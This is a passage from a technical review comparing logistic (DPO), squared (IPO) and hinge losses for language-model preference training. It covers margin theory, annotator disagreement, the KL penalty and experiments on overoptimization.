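Adam's larger steps do not necessarily speed up convergence to the maximum-margin direction. Soudry and colleagues ran Adam on a small example for two million epochs, and the weights did not approach that direction. For language models trained with Adam, the prediction that the weights grow is therefore safer than the prediction about their direction.

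According to *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018), the starting point has no lasting effect on gradient descent with the logistic loss, but it does affect the solution for losses that reach their minimum at a finite margin, such as the squared loss. This dependence is less of a problem in preference training, where the change in parameters starts at zero. If there are more features than pairs, the squared loss then leads to the shortest weight vector that puts every margin at exactly 1.

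### Deep networks

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extend the logistic result beyond linear models. A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its parameters by c multiplies its output by c^L. Many simple image classifiers are homogeneous if they have no bias terms, with L equal to the number of layers. Lyu and Li show that once the training loss falls below a certain threshold, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases. The parameters tend towards directions that satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, although in a nonlinear network such a direction need not have the largest margin overall.

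In their experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the normalized margin was still rising slowly after 10,000 epochs (passes through the data). It became several times larger when they raised the learning rate as the loss fell.

Preference training violates the theorem's homogeneity assumption. The log-ratio margin Δ starts at zero for every pair, so under homogeneity it would stay at zero if we doubled all the initial parameters. But doubling them produces a different model with nonzero margins. The theorem therefore wouldn't apply directly to Δ even if the underlying network were homogeneous.

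### When every pair is a support vector

In the two-pair example, the squared loss did badly because it had to pull the easy pair back. With enough features, that conflict can disappear. Suppose each pair also has a private feature of size c that the other pair lacks, so that the differences become (1, 0, c, 0) for the hard pair and (3, 1, 0, c) for the easy one. The squared-loss solution is a combination of these two vectors, with coefficients proportional to 7 + c² for the hard pair and c² − 2 for the easy one. If c² is below 2, the easy pair's coefficient is negative, so the solution subtracts that pair's vector. If c² is above 2, both coefficients are positive and both margins are 1. These are the conditions for the SVM solution, so both pairs are support vectors and the two solutions are identical. At c = 2, the weights are about (0.28, 0.03, 0.36, 0.07), and feature 2 has a small positive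 weight.

*Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (Muthukumar, Narang et al., 2020) proves that with n training points and more than 10n log n + n − 1 independent standard Gaussian features, every point is a support vector with probability at least 1 − 2/n. For 1,000 points, about 70,000 features are enough. The SVM and the squared loss then give the same weights, and the logistic loss converges to the same direction. In simulations with features of unequal strength, every point became a support vector well outside the range the theorem covers.

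*On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu, 2020) later broadened the sufficient conditions for this and proved a nearly matching converse. *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features* (Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu, 2021) showed that, for this to happen with independent features, the dimension has to grow faster than the number of examples, and that the change is abrupt with Gaussian features.

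By parameter count, language models are far past the threshold. For the 36,299 pairs in Kruzhilov's experiments, the formula requires about 3.8 million features, and the model had four billion parameters. But this count is misleading if many pairs differ in the same few ways, for instance if the chosen responses tend to be longer. The pairs are then more like (1, 0) and (3, 1) than like vectors with large private features. Private features also carry no information about other pairs, and at c = 2 the hard pair gets 72% of its margin from one.

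Experiments with ordinary classifiers also give little reason to dismiss the squared loss. In *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, Hui and Belkin (2020) compared it with cross-entropy, the extension of the logistic loss to many classes, on 28 tasks in language, speech and vision. They kept published settings that other researchers had tuned for cross-entropy, changing only the learning rate and, for tasks with many classes, the scaling of the loss. The squared loss did at least as well on 22 of the tasks. It cut the character error rate on one speech dataset from 10.7% to 9.7%, while cross-entropy did slightly better in vision. Hui and Belkin also cite a 2002 thesis by Ryan Rifkin, who found the squared loss about as good as the SVM on a wide range of problems.

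Later theoretical work supports both sides. *Super-fast Rates of Convergence for Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) proves fast learning rates for networks trained with the squared loss under a hard-margin condition, which excludes inputs whose two possible labels are almost equally likely. Preference data contain many such inputs. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) finds a disadvantage when the squared loss is applied to predicted probabilities. The learning speed is multiplied by K/(K−1) · p(1 − p), where K is the number of classes and p is the probability of the correct one. At the start, when p = 1/K, this factor equals 1/K, so with 1,000 classes learning begins 1,000 times more slowly. The squared preference loss avoids this slowdown because it acts directly on the margin.

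### What changes when the classifier is a language model?

To apply the linear theory to a language model, we can approximate the model by a linear one near its starting point. For a small change in parameters, the scaled margin of a pair is roughly the dot product of that change with β∇Δ, computed at the reference model. Here β∇Δ corresponds to x in the linear theory and the change in parameters to w.

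Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, apply this approximation to DPO and predict that the update will come to depend on a small group of hard pairs. They test this by adding up the push σ(−u) that each pair receives over training. In the two-pair example, the hard pair's share of this total would be 50% at the start and 96% by time 1,000. When they trained GPT-2, a small older model, on 1,000 pairs, the share received by the top tenth of pairs rose from 11% after one epoch to about 40% after 1,000 epochs. In the larger Llama-3-8B, it rose from 12% to 52% within three epochs.

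These numbers support the idea that easy pairs quickly lose influence under the logistic loss. They are weaker evidence for margin maximization, because any pair that training fails to order correctly, including a mislabelled one, will also accumulate a large total. They also don't show whether every pair is a support vector, because all the coefficients could be positive and still very unequal. *Position* (2026), an essay on research methods, gives a more direct test, which is to check, after a network has fitted its training data, whether its normalized margin keeps rising and whether its final layer turns towards the SVM direction.

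Even if the direction does transfer, scale affects a preference-trained model in a way it doesn't affect a classifier. A classifier uses only the sign of w · x, so multiplying w by a hundred changes none of its answers. In a preference-trained model, the margin determines how far the odds between two responses have moved, and the model samples its responses according to those odds. The optimal policy depends on the reward only through r(y)/β, so multiplying all the learned rewards by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. If continued training with the logistic loss triples every margin, a model trained at β = 0.1 therefore ends up where the original rewards would have put it at β = 0.033, which effectively weakens the KL penalty even though its coefficient hasn't changed.

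In the example, training with any of the three losses gives the wrong order for a held-out pair with x = (−0.2, 0), so accuracy on this pair is the same, but the margins differ. Under the hinge and squared losses, the margin is −0.2, which at β = 0.1 means that training has multiplied the odds of the rejected response by about 7. Under the logistic loss at time 1,000, the margin is −1.38, and the factor is about a million.

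Soudry and colleagues observed the equivalent in an image classifier. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9% while its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The network made fewer mistakes but was much more confident about those that remained. They advise developers to use the error, not the loss, to decide when to stop training. That is sensible for a classifier, but in preference training the same rise in loss can mean that the model has moved a lot of probability towards responses people rejected. Accuracy alone could hide that deterioration.

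Muthukumar and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the same caution. They identify settings in which a solution gets almost every sign right on new data, but its magnitudes are so poor that its squared error is no better than that of always predicting zero. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference margin should match the log-odds of the annotators' choices, so a guarantee that its sign is right isn't enough.

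### Do short training runs reach this regime?

The results for the logistic loss describe the limit of very long training. Lyu and Li trained for 10,000 epochs and Soudry and colleagues for 4,000, but Sasaki and Sato trained their larger models for three. At first each loss pushes all pairs equally hard, so in the example training starts along (4, 1) under all three losses, 14° from the maximum-margin direction. The losses begin to differ only as the easy pair's margin grows larger than the rest.

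The squared loss also takes time to harm the ranking. Its second weight first rises to about 0.06, then falls through zero when the first weight is 0.39, and approaches −2 only much later. The last stretch is about 120 times slower than the first because the two pairs' differences point in nearly the same direction, so separating their effects takes many small corrections. When the second weight crosses zero, the weights point exactly in the maximum-margin direction, and stopping training there would give a better ranking than the finished hinge run does.

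Lyu and Li's long-run results for the logistic loss require the total loss over all training examples to be below log 2, which guarantees that every example is correctly classified. Spread evenly over 36,299 pairs, this means a scaled margin of about 11 on each. The held-out averages given earlier for Kruzhilov's runs on that many pairs reach only 3.7. The threshold is sufficient but not necessary, and margins are usually higher on training pairs than on held-out ones, but the large gap suggests that these runs were far from the long-run regime. At the smaller values of β, a pair at the average margin still received most of its initial push, so the hardest pairs did not yet dominate training.

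## What margin does each loss aim for when annotators agree, and when they do not?

Large-margin theory assumes that every training pair has one correct order, but annotators often disagree, so the same comparison can enter the data with either label. The two labels push the margin in opposite directions, and it settles where the pushes balance.

Let p be the fraction of annotators who prefer response A to response B, and let u be the scaled margin of A over B. A label in favour of A contributes a loss of f(u). A label in favour of B reverses the margin and contributes f(−u). The expected loss is

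p · f(u) + (1 − p) · f(−u)

At a smooth minimum its slope is zero, which gives

p / (1 − p) = f′(−u) / f′(u)

For the logistic loss, the right-hand side is exp(u), so the ideal margin is log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of the annotators' choice. When p = 0.9, the ideal margin is 2.20. At that margin, nine labels in ten push the margin up with strength 0.1 and one in ten pushes it down with strength 0.9, so the pushes cancel on average.

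For the squared loss, the right-hand side is (1 + u)/(1 − u), and the ideal margin is 2p − 1.

When u lies between −1 and 1, the hinge loss has a slope of −1 on both sides, so the pushes balance only if p is exactly 1/2. Otherwise the expected loss in that range is the straight line 1 − (2p − 1)u, which falls towards the majority's side. Beyond the corner, only the minority's labels have any effect, and they push the margin back. The ideal margin is therefore the sign of 2p − 1, which is 1 if most annotators prefer A and −1 if most prefer B.

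| Share preferring A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0 | 0.41 | 2.20 | infinite |
| Squared | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Hinge | anything from −1 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (or more) |

Under full agreement, every margin from 1 upwards minimizes the hinge loss.

These differences are large in terms of odds. At β = 0.1, when annotators split 60–40, the ideal margin multiplies the odds of the preferred response by about 7 under the squared loss, 58 under the logistic loss and 22,000 under the hinge loss. When annotators all agree, the factor also reaches about 22,000 under the squared loss and has no limit under the logistic loss.

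Under the hinge loss, the 60–40 pair takes five times as long as a unanimous one to reach u = 1 with small gradient steps. This is because the net push is 2p − 1, which is 0.2 for the 60–40 pair and 1 for the unanimous one. A short training run can therefore leave disputed pairs with smaller margins, even though both kinds of pair would eventually reach the same margin.

### Getting the order right

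All three losses put the ideal margin on the majority's side. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, call this property classification calibration. It requires that, whenever p differs from 1/2, the lowest expected loss among margins that are zero or have the wrong sign is strictly higher than the lowest among all margins. They prove that a convex loss has this property exactly when it is differentiable at u = 0 with a negative slope.

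A convex, decreasing loss can fail to favor the response most annotators prefer if it has a kink at zero. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to exp(−2u) for negative u and exp(−u) for positive u. For any p between 1/3 and 2/3, its ideal margin is exactly 0, so a 60–40 pair gets the same ideal margin as a tie. The hinge loss has its kink at u = 1, where it does not affect the sign of the ideal margin.

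A model's excess loss is the gap between its expected loss and the lowest possible one, and its excess error is the same gap for ordering mistakes. The excess error is at most the excess loss under the hinge loss, and at most its square root under the squared loss. For the logistic loss, Wills and colleagues give a bound of √2 times the square root. Cutting the excess loss by a factor of 100 therefore cuts the hinge bound by a factor of 100, but the other two by only a factor of 10. This favours the hinge loss if only the order matters.

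These guarantees assume that a model can give each pair any margin. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, show how the guarantees can fail for neural networks, which tend to give near-synonymous responses nearly equal scores. Suppose annotators always prefer one of two such responses, but no available model can separate their scores by more than 0.001. A model that gives both the same score has a logistic loss within about 0.0005 of the best achievable, even though it hasn't learned the order. The argument requires a limit on how far the scores can grow, because a model could otherwise widen any small gap by scaling its scores up. And if two responses are near-synonyms, ranking them wrongly does little damage.

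### Saturation and calibration are different properties

Calibration can also have a stronger meaning, that we can recover p from the margin u. The logistic and squared losses are calibrated in this sense if training reaches the ideal margins, with p = σ(u) for the logistic loss and p = (1 + u)/2 for the squared loss. The hinge loss isn't, because a margin of 1 could come from 60% agreement or from 100%.

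The ordinary hinge has the same ideal margin, u = 1, for every majority from just over 50% upwards, because its push drops from full strength to nothing at that point. The squared hinge, max(0, 1 − u)², also stops pushing at u = 1, but its push fades smoothly as the margin approaches 1. Each level of agreement therefore has its own balance point, and the ideal margin is 2p − 1 whenever annotators disagree at all. Since both losses saturate, the hinge's single target must come from the abrupt drop rather than from saturation.

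*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) lists the logistic, exponential, squared and squared hinge losses as "strongly proper". This means, roughly, that an error in the implied probability raises the expected loss at least in proportion to the square of that error. The ordinary hinge loss is not strongly proper.

In exchange, the hinge loss can ignore more of the data. *Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2007) works out this trade-off for kernel classifiers (linear classifiers in a very large feature space) as the dataset grows. If the labels on every example split 90–10, only 20% of the examples remain support vectors under the hinge loss. The 10% with minority labels all push, and an equal weight of majority labels balances them. Under the squared hinge, all the examples remain support vectors. A mixture of one third squared hinge and two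 thirds ordinary hinge keeps 40% of them, and p can be recovered from its margin only when p is between 1/4 and 3/4.

### When margins have to add up

So far each pair has had its own margin, but the margins of A over B and B over C must add up to the margin of A over C. In the earlier example that fits the Bradley-Terry model, A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% and A beats C 90%. The table assumes that all three comparisons are equally common.

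| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ideal and achieved | 1.10 | 1.10 | 2.20 |
| Squared, ideal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Squared, achieved | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| Hinge, ideal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hinge, achieved | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only the logistic loss has ideal margins that are consistent with each other, because log-odds add up under the Bradley-Terry model. The squared loss is minimized by a compromise between its ideal margins. The hinge loss is minimized with the third margin at 2, since lowering that margin would increase the loss on the other two pairs by more than it would reduce the loss on the third.

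The logistic loss also has to compromise when preferences violate the Bradley-Terry model. Wills and colleagues measure the violation by adding the log-odds around a triangle of responses, from A to B to C and back to A. The sum is zero for every triangle if and only if the model holds. If annotators preferred A to B, B to C and A to C 75% of the time each, the sum would be 1.10, and the best logistic fit would predict 68%, 68% and 82%.

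### Why unanimous preferences defeat the KL penalty

The infinite entry in the first table is the basis of the best-known argument against the logistic loss. Azar and colleagues start from a general objective:

average Ψ(probability that y beats y′) − τ · KL(π, π_ref)

Here y comes from the model in training, y′ comes from the distribution μ that produced the training responses, and Ψ is any increasing function. If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the best policy is the one that both RLHF and DPO would find.

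The log-odds function has no upper limit. Raising a preference from 99% to 99.6% adds the same reward as raising one from 50% to 73%. At 100% the reward gap is infinite, and the best policy gives the rejected response a probability of zero. The penalty coefficient β then has no influence, because an infinite gap divided by any β is still infinite.

The logistic loss can call for an infinite margin even when people disagree about which response is better, because the few annotators who label a pair may still all agree. If 80% of people prefer A, three annotators will all agree 52% of the time. With only one annotator per pair, as is common in preference datasets, the recorded preference is always 100% one way or the other, so fitting almost any such dataset perfectly requires infinite margins.

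RLHF has the same problem in theory, since its reward model is often trained with the same logistic loss. Azar and colleagues argue that the problem is less severe in practice because developers regularize the reward model and it underfits the data, so the rewards stay finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

### How IPO keeps the penalty working

Their solution is to make Ψ the identity, so that the reward is the preference probability itself and can't exceed 1. Write w(y) for the win rate of y, the average probability that it beats a response drawn from μ. The objective becomes the average of w(y) minus the KL penalty. It has the same form as the RLHF objective, so its solution does too:

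π_opt(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(w(y)/τ)

Comparing two responses removes the normalizing constant and leaves

Δ = (w(y) − w(y′)) / τ

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so no log-ratio margin can exceed 1/τ, however strongly people agree. A model could learn these margins by regression, minimizing the average squared difference between Δ and the right-hand side, but the win rates are unknown.

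Azar and colleagues show that a single label can replace the difference in win rates, w(y) − w(y′), in the regression. Let I be 1 if the annotator prefers y to y′ and 0 otherwise, and use I/τ as the target. The regression keeps the same solution, even though for two equally good responses I averages 1/2 and the difference in win rates is 0. When we expand the two squares, they differ only in terms that don't involve the model and in the averages of Δ · I and Δ · (w(y) − w(y′)). Here Δ = s(y) − s(y′), where s(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Because both responses come independently from μ, whose average win rate against itself is 1/2, both averages equal the average of (2w(y) − 1) · s(y). Using each label in both directions then gives the familiar target of 1/(2τ), or u = 1.

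With two responses, a uniform reference model and a unanimous preference, the preferred response's probability at the IPO optimum is σ(1/(2τ)). That is 99% at τ = 0.1, 62% at τ = 1 and 51% at τ = 10. At the logistic loss's optimum, the probability is 100% in every case.

One drawback is that a win rate depends on which responses it is measured against. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) makes this explicit by writing IPO's optimum as a function of both μ and the reference model. In the three-response example, the squared loss gives A over B a margin of 0.43 if μ is uniform, but only about 0.30 if nearly all sampled responses are C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the logistic optimum is 1.10 in both cases.

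### The three-response experiment

Azar and colleagues tested the argument on the toy problem described earlier, with y₁, y₂ and y₃ consistently ranked in that order. They trained a policy with one free parameter per response for 18,000 Adam steps and repeated each run ten times. DPO converged to answering y₁ whatever the value of τ, while IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference model as τ grew. By the formula above, IPO's probability for y₁ is 96% for τ = 0.1, 45% for τ = 1 and 34% for τ = 10.

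The experiment confirms the derivation, but its conditions are about as unfavourable to the logistic loss as possible. The labels never conflict, no other data constrain the parameters, and with a learning rate of 0.01, Adam could move each parameter by well over 100 units during the run.

Azar and colleagues also report, less convincingly, that DPO drives the probability of a third response, which never wins, to zero. This would matter in practice, since most responses in a preference dataset appear only once and half of those lose. However, their printed dataset contains only two opposite labels on a single pair, and with this type of policy those labels do not push the third response's probability up or down. The effect does occur if the third response appears in the data and always loses.

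In the other example, y₄ beats each of its three rivals 75% of the time, while y₁ beats one rival 99% of the time and loses to the other two 75% of the time. They report that at τ = 0.1 IPO favours y₄ and DPO favours y₁. But if all comparisons are equally common, the exact minimum of either loss ranks responses by average win rate, which is 75% for y₄ and about 50% for y₁. The reported disagreement must have another cause, such as uneven sampling or incomplete training.

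### Do real data behave as if they were unanimous?

Tang and colleagues reply that real preferences are "almost never deterministic". Any disagreement does restore the influence of β, because the ideal log-ratio margin is then finite and equals log(p/(1 − p))/β. But the margin can still be very large, such as 46 at 99% agreement and β = 0.1, which multiplies the odds by nearly 10²⁰.

This reply concerns what people prefer, but Azar and colleagues also worry about what the dataset records. When each pair has one label, disagreement can limit the margins only if the model averages over similar pairs, which shared parameters make possible. For example, 100 pairs might all differ in politeness, with 80 labels favouring the politer response and 20 the other. If the model can use only that difference, the logistic loss is lowest at a margin of log 4, or about 1.39, the same as if 100 annotators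 had split 80 to 20 on one pair.

If each pair also has a private feature of the same size as the shared one, the model can memorize all 100 labels, and the ideal margins are infinite again. But at the start of gradient descent, the shared weight moves 60 times as fast as any private weight because it sums the gradients from all the pairs. It gets close to 1.39 before the private weights have grown much, so the model learns the average preference first and memorizes individual labels later.

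How much this helps depends on when training stops. In Kruzhilov's run at β = 0.075, the average held-out margin was u = 1.6, which corresponds to a predicted agreement of 83%, far from unanimity. Tang and colleagues also found that, in practice, β still controlled how far the logistic loss moved models from their starting point. Models stayed near it with β = 100 but easily moved far away with β = 0.01. The claim that β has no effect therefore applies only to the end point of unlimited training. In shorter runs, β, the learning rate and the number of steps all matter, and the developer has to choose them well. Experiments with deliberately flipped labels test more directly how well each loss averages out disagreement.

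### One target for every pair

The squared loss also depends on averaging, because its ideal margin of 2p − 1 assumes that the model is trained on both labels in the right proportions. If the model memorizes one label per pair, the target margin is 1 for every pair, and the squared loss captures the strength of a preference no better than the hinge loss does.

Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, objects that IPO's uniform target overstates small preferences and understates large ones. A target of u = 1 is higher than the Bradley-Terry log-odds for pairs with less than 73% agreement and lower for pairs with more. Mohri and Zhong similarly object that any uniform margin forces a model to create artificial differences between near-synonymous responses.

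The objection is weaker when averaging works. The squared loss's ideal margin is 0.2 at 60% agreement and 0.8 at 90%, so it is still larger for the stronger preference. Halving β doubles the log-ratio margins, making them equivalent to 0.4 and 1.6 at the original β. The smaller margin is then close to the logistic loss's 0.41, but the larger is still well below the logistic loss's 2.20.

Rho also tested a proposed alternative that first trains a reward model, then uses it to set a separate target for each pair. On Reddit summaries, with a seven-billion-parameter model and another language model as judge, this method beat IPO by a net 65 to 68 percentage points (wins minus losses) and DPO by 31 to 35. IPO therefore seems to have done considerably worse than DPO, and Rho attributes this to IPO's rigid target.

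The ablation makes that explanation doubtful. Rho's method strengthens small preferences and weakens large ones, the same two distortions a uniform target introduces. A version that only strengthened small preferences beat the original model by a net 80 to 83 points, and one that only weakened large preferences did so by 48 to 52, compared with 42 to 45 for standard DPO. If both distortions help in moderation, IPO's poor result may come from applying them too strongly, or from the choice of β, which Rho tuned over only three values. Tang and colleagues found the squared loss roughly on par with the others on the same kind of summaries, which also suggests that a uniform target alone doesn't explain such a large gap.

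## Do losses that saturate overoptimize less?

At the same β, the squared loss keeps a model closer to the reference model than the logistic loss does, and in one experiment it also overoptimized less. The hinge loss saturates too, but in that experiment it behaved much like the logistic loss. Most of the differences disappear when researchers compare models at the same KL divergence or tune β separately for each loss. Nearly all the direct evidence on the hinge loss dates from 2024 and comes from models that are small by current standards.

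### Equal β or equal KL?

Suppose a model trained with the squared loss writes better summaries than one trained with the logistic loss at the same β. The squared loss may have improved the summaries more for the same amount of change to the model. Or it may just have changed the model less, which the logistic loss would also have done with a larger β. We can distinguish these explanations by comparing the losses at equal KL divergence instead of equal β.

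A formula for overoptimization shows how much this matters. Gao and colleagues fitted it to models trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model, and Rafailov and colleagues found that it also describes win rates after direct preference training:

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL

R is the gain in quality over the reference model, and a and b are constants that depend on the setting. (The original letters are α and β, but that β is unrelated to the coefficient in the loss.) The gain peaks at d* = exp(a/b − 1). As a share of the peak, the gain at distance d is x · (1 − log x), where x = d/d*. At half the best distance, a model has 85% of the peak gain, but at twice the best distance it has only 61%, and at 2.7 times it has none.

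Suppose both losses follow this curve, but at any given β the logistic loss moves the model twice as far. A factor of two is realistic because the ideal logistic margin is twice the squared one when annotators are almost evenly split, 2.2 times at 75% agreement and 2.7 times at 90%, and d grows in proportion to the margins for small changes. The table shows an invented sweep in which the logistic loss does best at β = 0.1, with distances in multiples of d*.

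| β | Distance, logistic | Gain, logistic | Distance, squared | Gain, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 60% | 0.125 | 38% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 85% | 0.25 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 100% | 0.5 | 85% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 61% | 1 | 100% |

Over this range, results with the logistic loss clearly rise and then fall, while results with the squared loss only improve. The squared loss can overoptimize too, since at β = 0.025 it would drop to 61% as well. At equal distance, the two losses always have the same gain.

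Comparing losses at equal β is still useful in practice, because developers often keep a default value. It is also relevant to Azar and colleagues' argument that β loses its influence under the logistic loss. But we need comparisons at equal KL or between well-tuned runs to find out whether saturation itself protects quality.

### At the same β, the squared loss drifts less

Rafailov and colleagues ran the best-known comparison in 2024. They fine-tuned open models from the Pythia family, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, on Reddit summaries. They then trained the models on 92,000 preference pairs with each of the three losses at seven values of β. Each run made one pass through the data, or about 720 steps. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones for 256 held-out posts, at four points during each run and at the end.

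With all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. At the smaller values of β, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best after a quarter of the data, then got worse as the divergence kept growing. Overoptimization therefore doesn't require repeated passes over the same pairs. It also doesn't require a loss that never stops pushing, because the losses constrain only the responses in the data, and the model's other possible responses can still change.

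DPO and SLiC performed similarly, while IPO reached a lower KL divergence at the same β and seemed less prone to overoptimization. At 6.9 billion parameters, quality declined little or not at all with IPO. The 1-billion-parameter models moved much further from the reference model than the larger models did at the same β, and their quality began to fall almost immediately under every loss.

The final KL divergence clearly depended on β for all three losses, so the KL penalty had an effect even with the logistic loss. Divergence was lower under IPO, which suggests that the squared loss enforces the penalty more tightly.

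The ideal margins may explain why the hinge loss, which stops at u = 1, resembled the logistic loss more than the squared one. On a pair where 73% of annotators agree, the ideal margin is u = 1.0 for the logistic loss, 1 for the hinge loss and 0.46 for the squared loss. If much of the data has agreement near that level, the hinge and logistic losses should move the model about equally far, and the squared loss about half as far. Training for a single pass is also consistent with this explanation, because the model sees each label only once and has little chance to memorize it. Still, the margins in these runs may not have had time to reach their ideal values.

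The initial slopes of the losses differ by a factor of up to four, but this probably explains little because the optimizer, RMSProp, rescales gradients much as Adam does. The ambiguity in IPO's β could matter more. The paper's formula gives a target of Δ = 1/β, but if the code used the 1/(2β) form, the smaller target alone would lower the divergence.

Sampling error is another concern. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 3.1 percentage points, so its 95% interval extends about 6 points either way. The interval for the difference between two models extends about 9 points, or somewhat less if testing both on the same prompts makes their errors partly cancel. Selecting the best result also biases it upward. If all 35 checkpoints evaluated for each loss and model size were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest measured win rate would still be more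 than 6 points too high on average. Noise is unlikely to produce the same hump across three losses and three model sizes, but it could create or hide a moderate difference between IPO and DPO.

To check that the hump wasn't specific to one model and dataset, Rafailov and colleagues also trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. The hump appeared again, but they tested only DPO and SLiC, so this experiment doesn't show whether IPO's advantage also holds there.

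It also isn't clear that IPO had a flatter curve. Its runs may not have reached the high KL divergences where the decline happens, as with the squared loss in the invented sweep. The fitted formula doesn't settle this. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in √KL fitted about equally well, so the data support a hump-shaped curve but don't favor one of these two formulas over the other.

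### At the same KL, the curves look alike

Tang and colleagues, also in 2024, made the comparison at equal KL in a setting where the true preferences are known. They trained an 11-billion-parameter judge model on summary comparisons, relabeled the whole dataset with it, and trained 110-million-parameter models on the new labels. The same judge scored the results, so a mismatch between the training labels and the judge's preferences could not lower a model's score.

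They also tested the exponential, Savage and squared hinge losses, besides the three main ones. Each run lasted 20,000 steps, with an evaluation every 2,000. If the batch size was 32, as in their related experiments, each run processed 640,000 pairs, about seven times as many as a run by Rafailov and colleagues. The score was the share of 256 prompts on which the judge preferred the model's summary to that of a strong opponent, which they had trained directly against the judge.

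Under every loss, quality rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. The peaks were about equally high and came at about the same KL divergence. The exponential loss peaked slightly higher, but Tang and colleagues think the difference may not be statistically significant. The peaks came at different values of β, near 1 for the squared loss and the squared hinge and near 10 for most of the others. These values are rough, since the paper gives about 1 for the logistic loss in one place and about 10 in another.

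This is the strongest evidence that saturation by itself does little for quality, because the losses could easily saturate here. At β = 10, a pair reaches u = 1 once the odds of the chosen response rise by only 11%. The labels came from a single model, so they were probably more consistent than labels from many people. Azar and colleagues' reasoning implies that consistent labels should have put the logistic loss at a disadvantage, but its curve looked like the others.

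The best values of β also suggest that stopping and pulling back do not explain what distinguishes the squared loss. The squared hinge stops pushing at u = 1 and never pulls a margin back down, yet its best β was about the same as the squared loss's. The ordinary hinge also stops pushing at u = 1, but its best β was larger. Ideal margins explain this grouping better. Whenever annotators disagree, the ideal margin is 2p − 1 for both the squared loss and the squared hinge, but it is the full margin of 1 for the ordinary hinge.

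The exponential loss fits this explanation less well. Its ideal margin is half the log-odds, or 0.55 at 75% agreement, which is close to the squared loss's 0.5. Yet at large β, the model drifted about as far with it as with the logistic loss. So the shape of the tail must also affect how far a model moves, even if it doesn't change the quality at a given distance.

This result may not apply elsewhere, because the models were tiny and the evaluation prompts came from the training set. With 256 prompts, the sampling error is similar to that in the Pythia experiment, and "similar curves" is a visual judgment about pooled results, so a modest advantage for one loss could go unnoticed.

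A second experiment used the original human labels, with models of 700 million parameters and Google's PaLM 2 as judge on 2,000 summaries. All six losses did best at β between 0.1 and 1, with similar peak performance, and they performed roughly equally in direct comparisons at β = 0.1. Tang and colleagues concluded that the choice of β matters more than the choice of loss. The sampling error is about 1.1 points, so a large difference would have shown up.

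The hump doesn't depend on measuring distance in one particular way. Rafailov and colleagues repeated their analysis with the KL divergence in the opposite direction, averaged over the reference model's responses. They estimated it from the chosen responses in the data, on the grounds that the reference model had learned to imitate such responses:

average of log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) ≈ −KL(π_ref, π)

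The left side should therefore be negative after any real change to the model, meaning that chosen responses lose probability on average. When they plotted win rates against the square root of this estimate, the win rates again rose and then fell. Summaries therefore got better as chosen responses lost some probability, and got worse only after the loss passed a certain point.

### Wider margins don't guarantee better text

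Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, asked whether a wider gap between the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses goes with better text. They trained two instruction-tuned versions of Cohere's Command R, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, on either UltraFeedback (62,600 training pairs) or a private collection of more than 100,000 pairs. For each loss they tried six settings and made at most one pass through the data.

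A reward model scored the model's answer and a competitor's answer to each of 433 prompts, and the logistic function converted the difference in scores into a win probability. Larger gaps between chosen and rejected responses were not associated with better performance. Under DPO and IPO, win probability fell when these gaps became very large, especially after 1,000 steps, about halfway through the UltraFeedback data. The best checkpoints tended to assign intermediate probabilities to both responses.

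Shi and colleagues also plotted win probability against the average log-probability of the chosen responses. A quadratic curve fit the data with 24% less error than a straight line for the smaller model and 26% less for the larger. A quadratic always fits at least as well as a line, but an improvement this large suggests real curvature. The average log-probability of chosen responses is also a measure of distance from the reference model, so this is probably the same hump as before. The measure is only rough here because Command R had not been fine-tuned on these chosen responses.

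IPO declined along with DPO in Shi and colleagues' experiments, which seems to conflict with the Pythia result. But they used peak learning rates of 0.000005 and 0.00001, which are 10 and 20 times the rate in the Pythia runs, and they didn't compare the losses at equal KL. With large steps and a distant target, a squared loss can take a model well past its best point before many pairs reach that target.

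Their hinge results are harder to interpret, because the method differs from the hinge in the other two studies. It compares average log-probabilities per token, without a reference model, and requires a gap of 1. For two responses of 200 tokens each, that is a total gap of 200, compared with a log-ratio margin of 10 for the normalized hinge at β = 0.1. It also includes a second term:

α · log(1 + exp(1 − log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen))))

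This term is a logistic loss on the chosen response alone, with an offset of 1, so its push never quite reaches zero. The six "hinge" settings varied α, the weight of this term, and left the hinge margin unchanged. The method as a whole doesn't saturate, so its results provide little evidence on whether a saturating loss protects quality.

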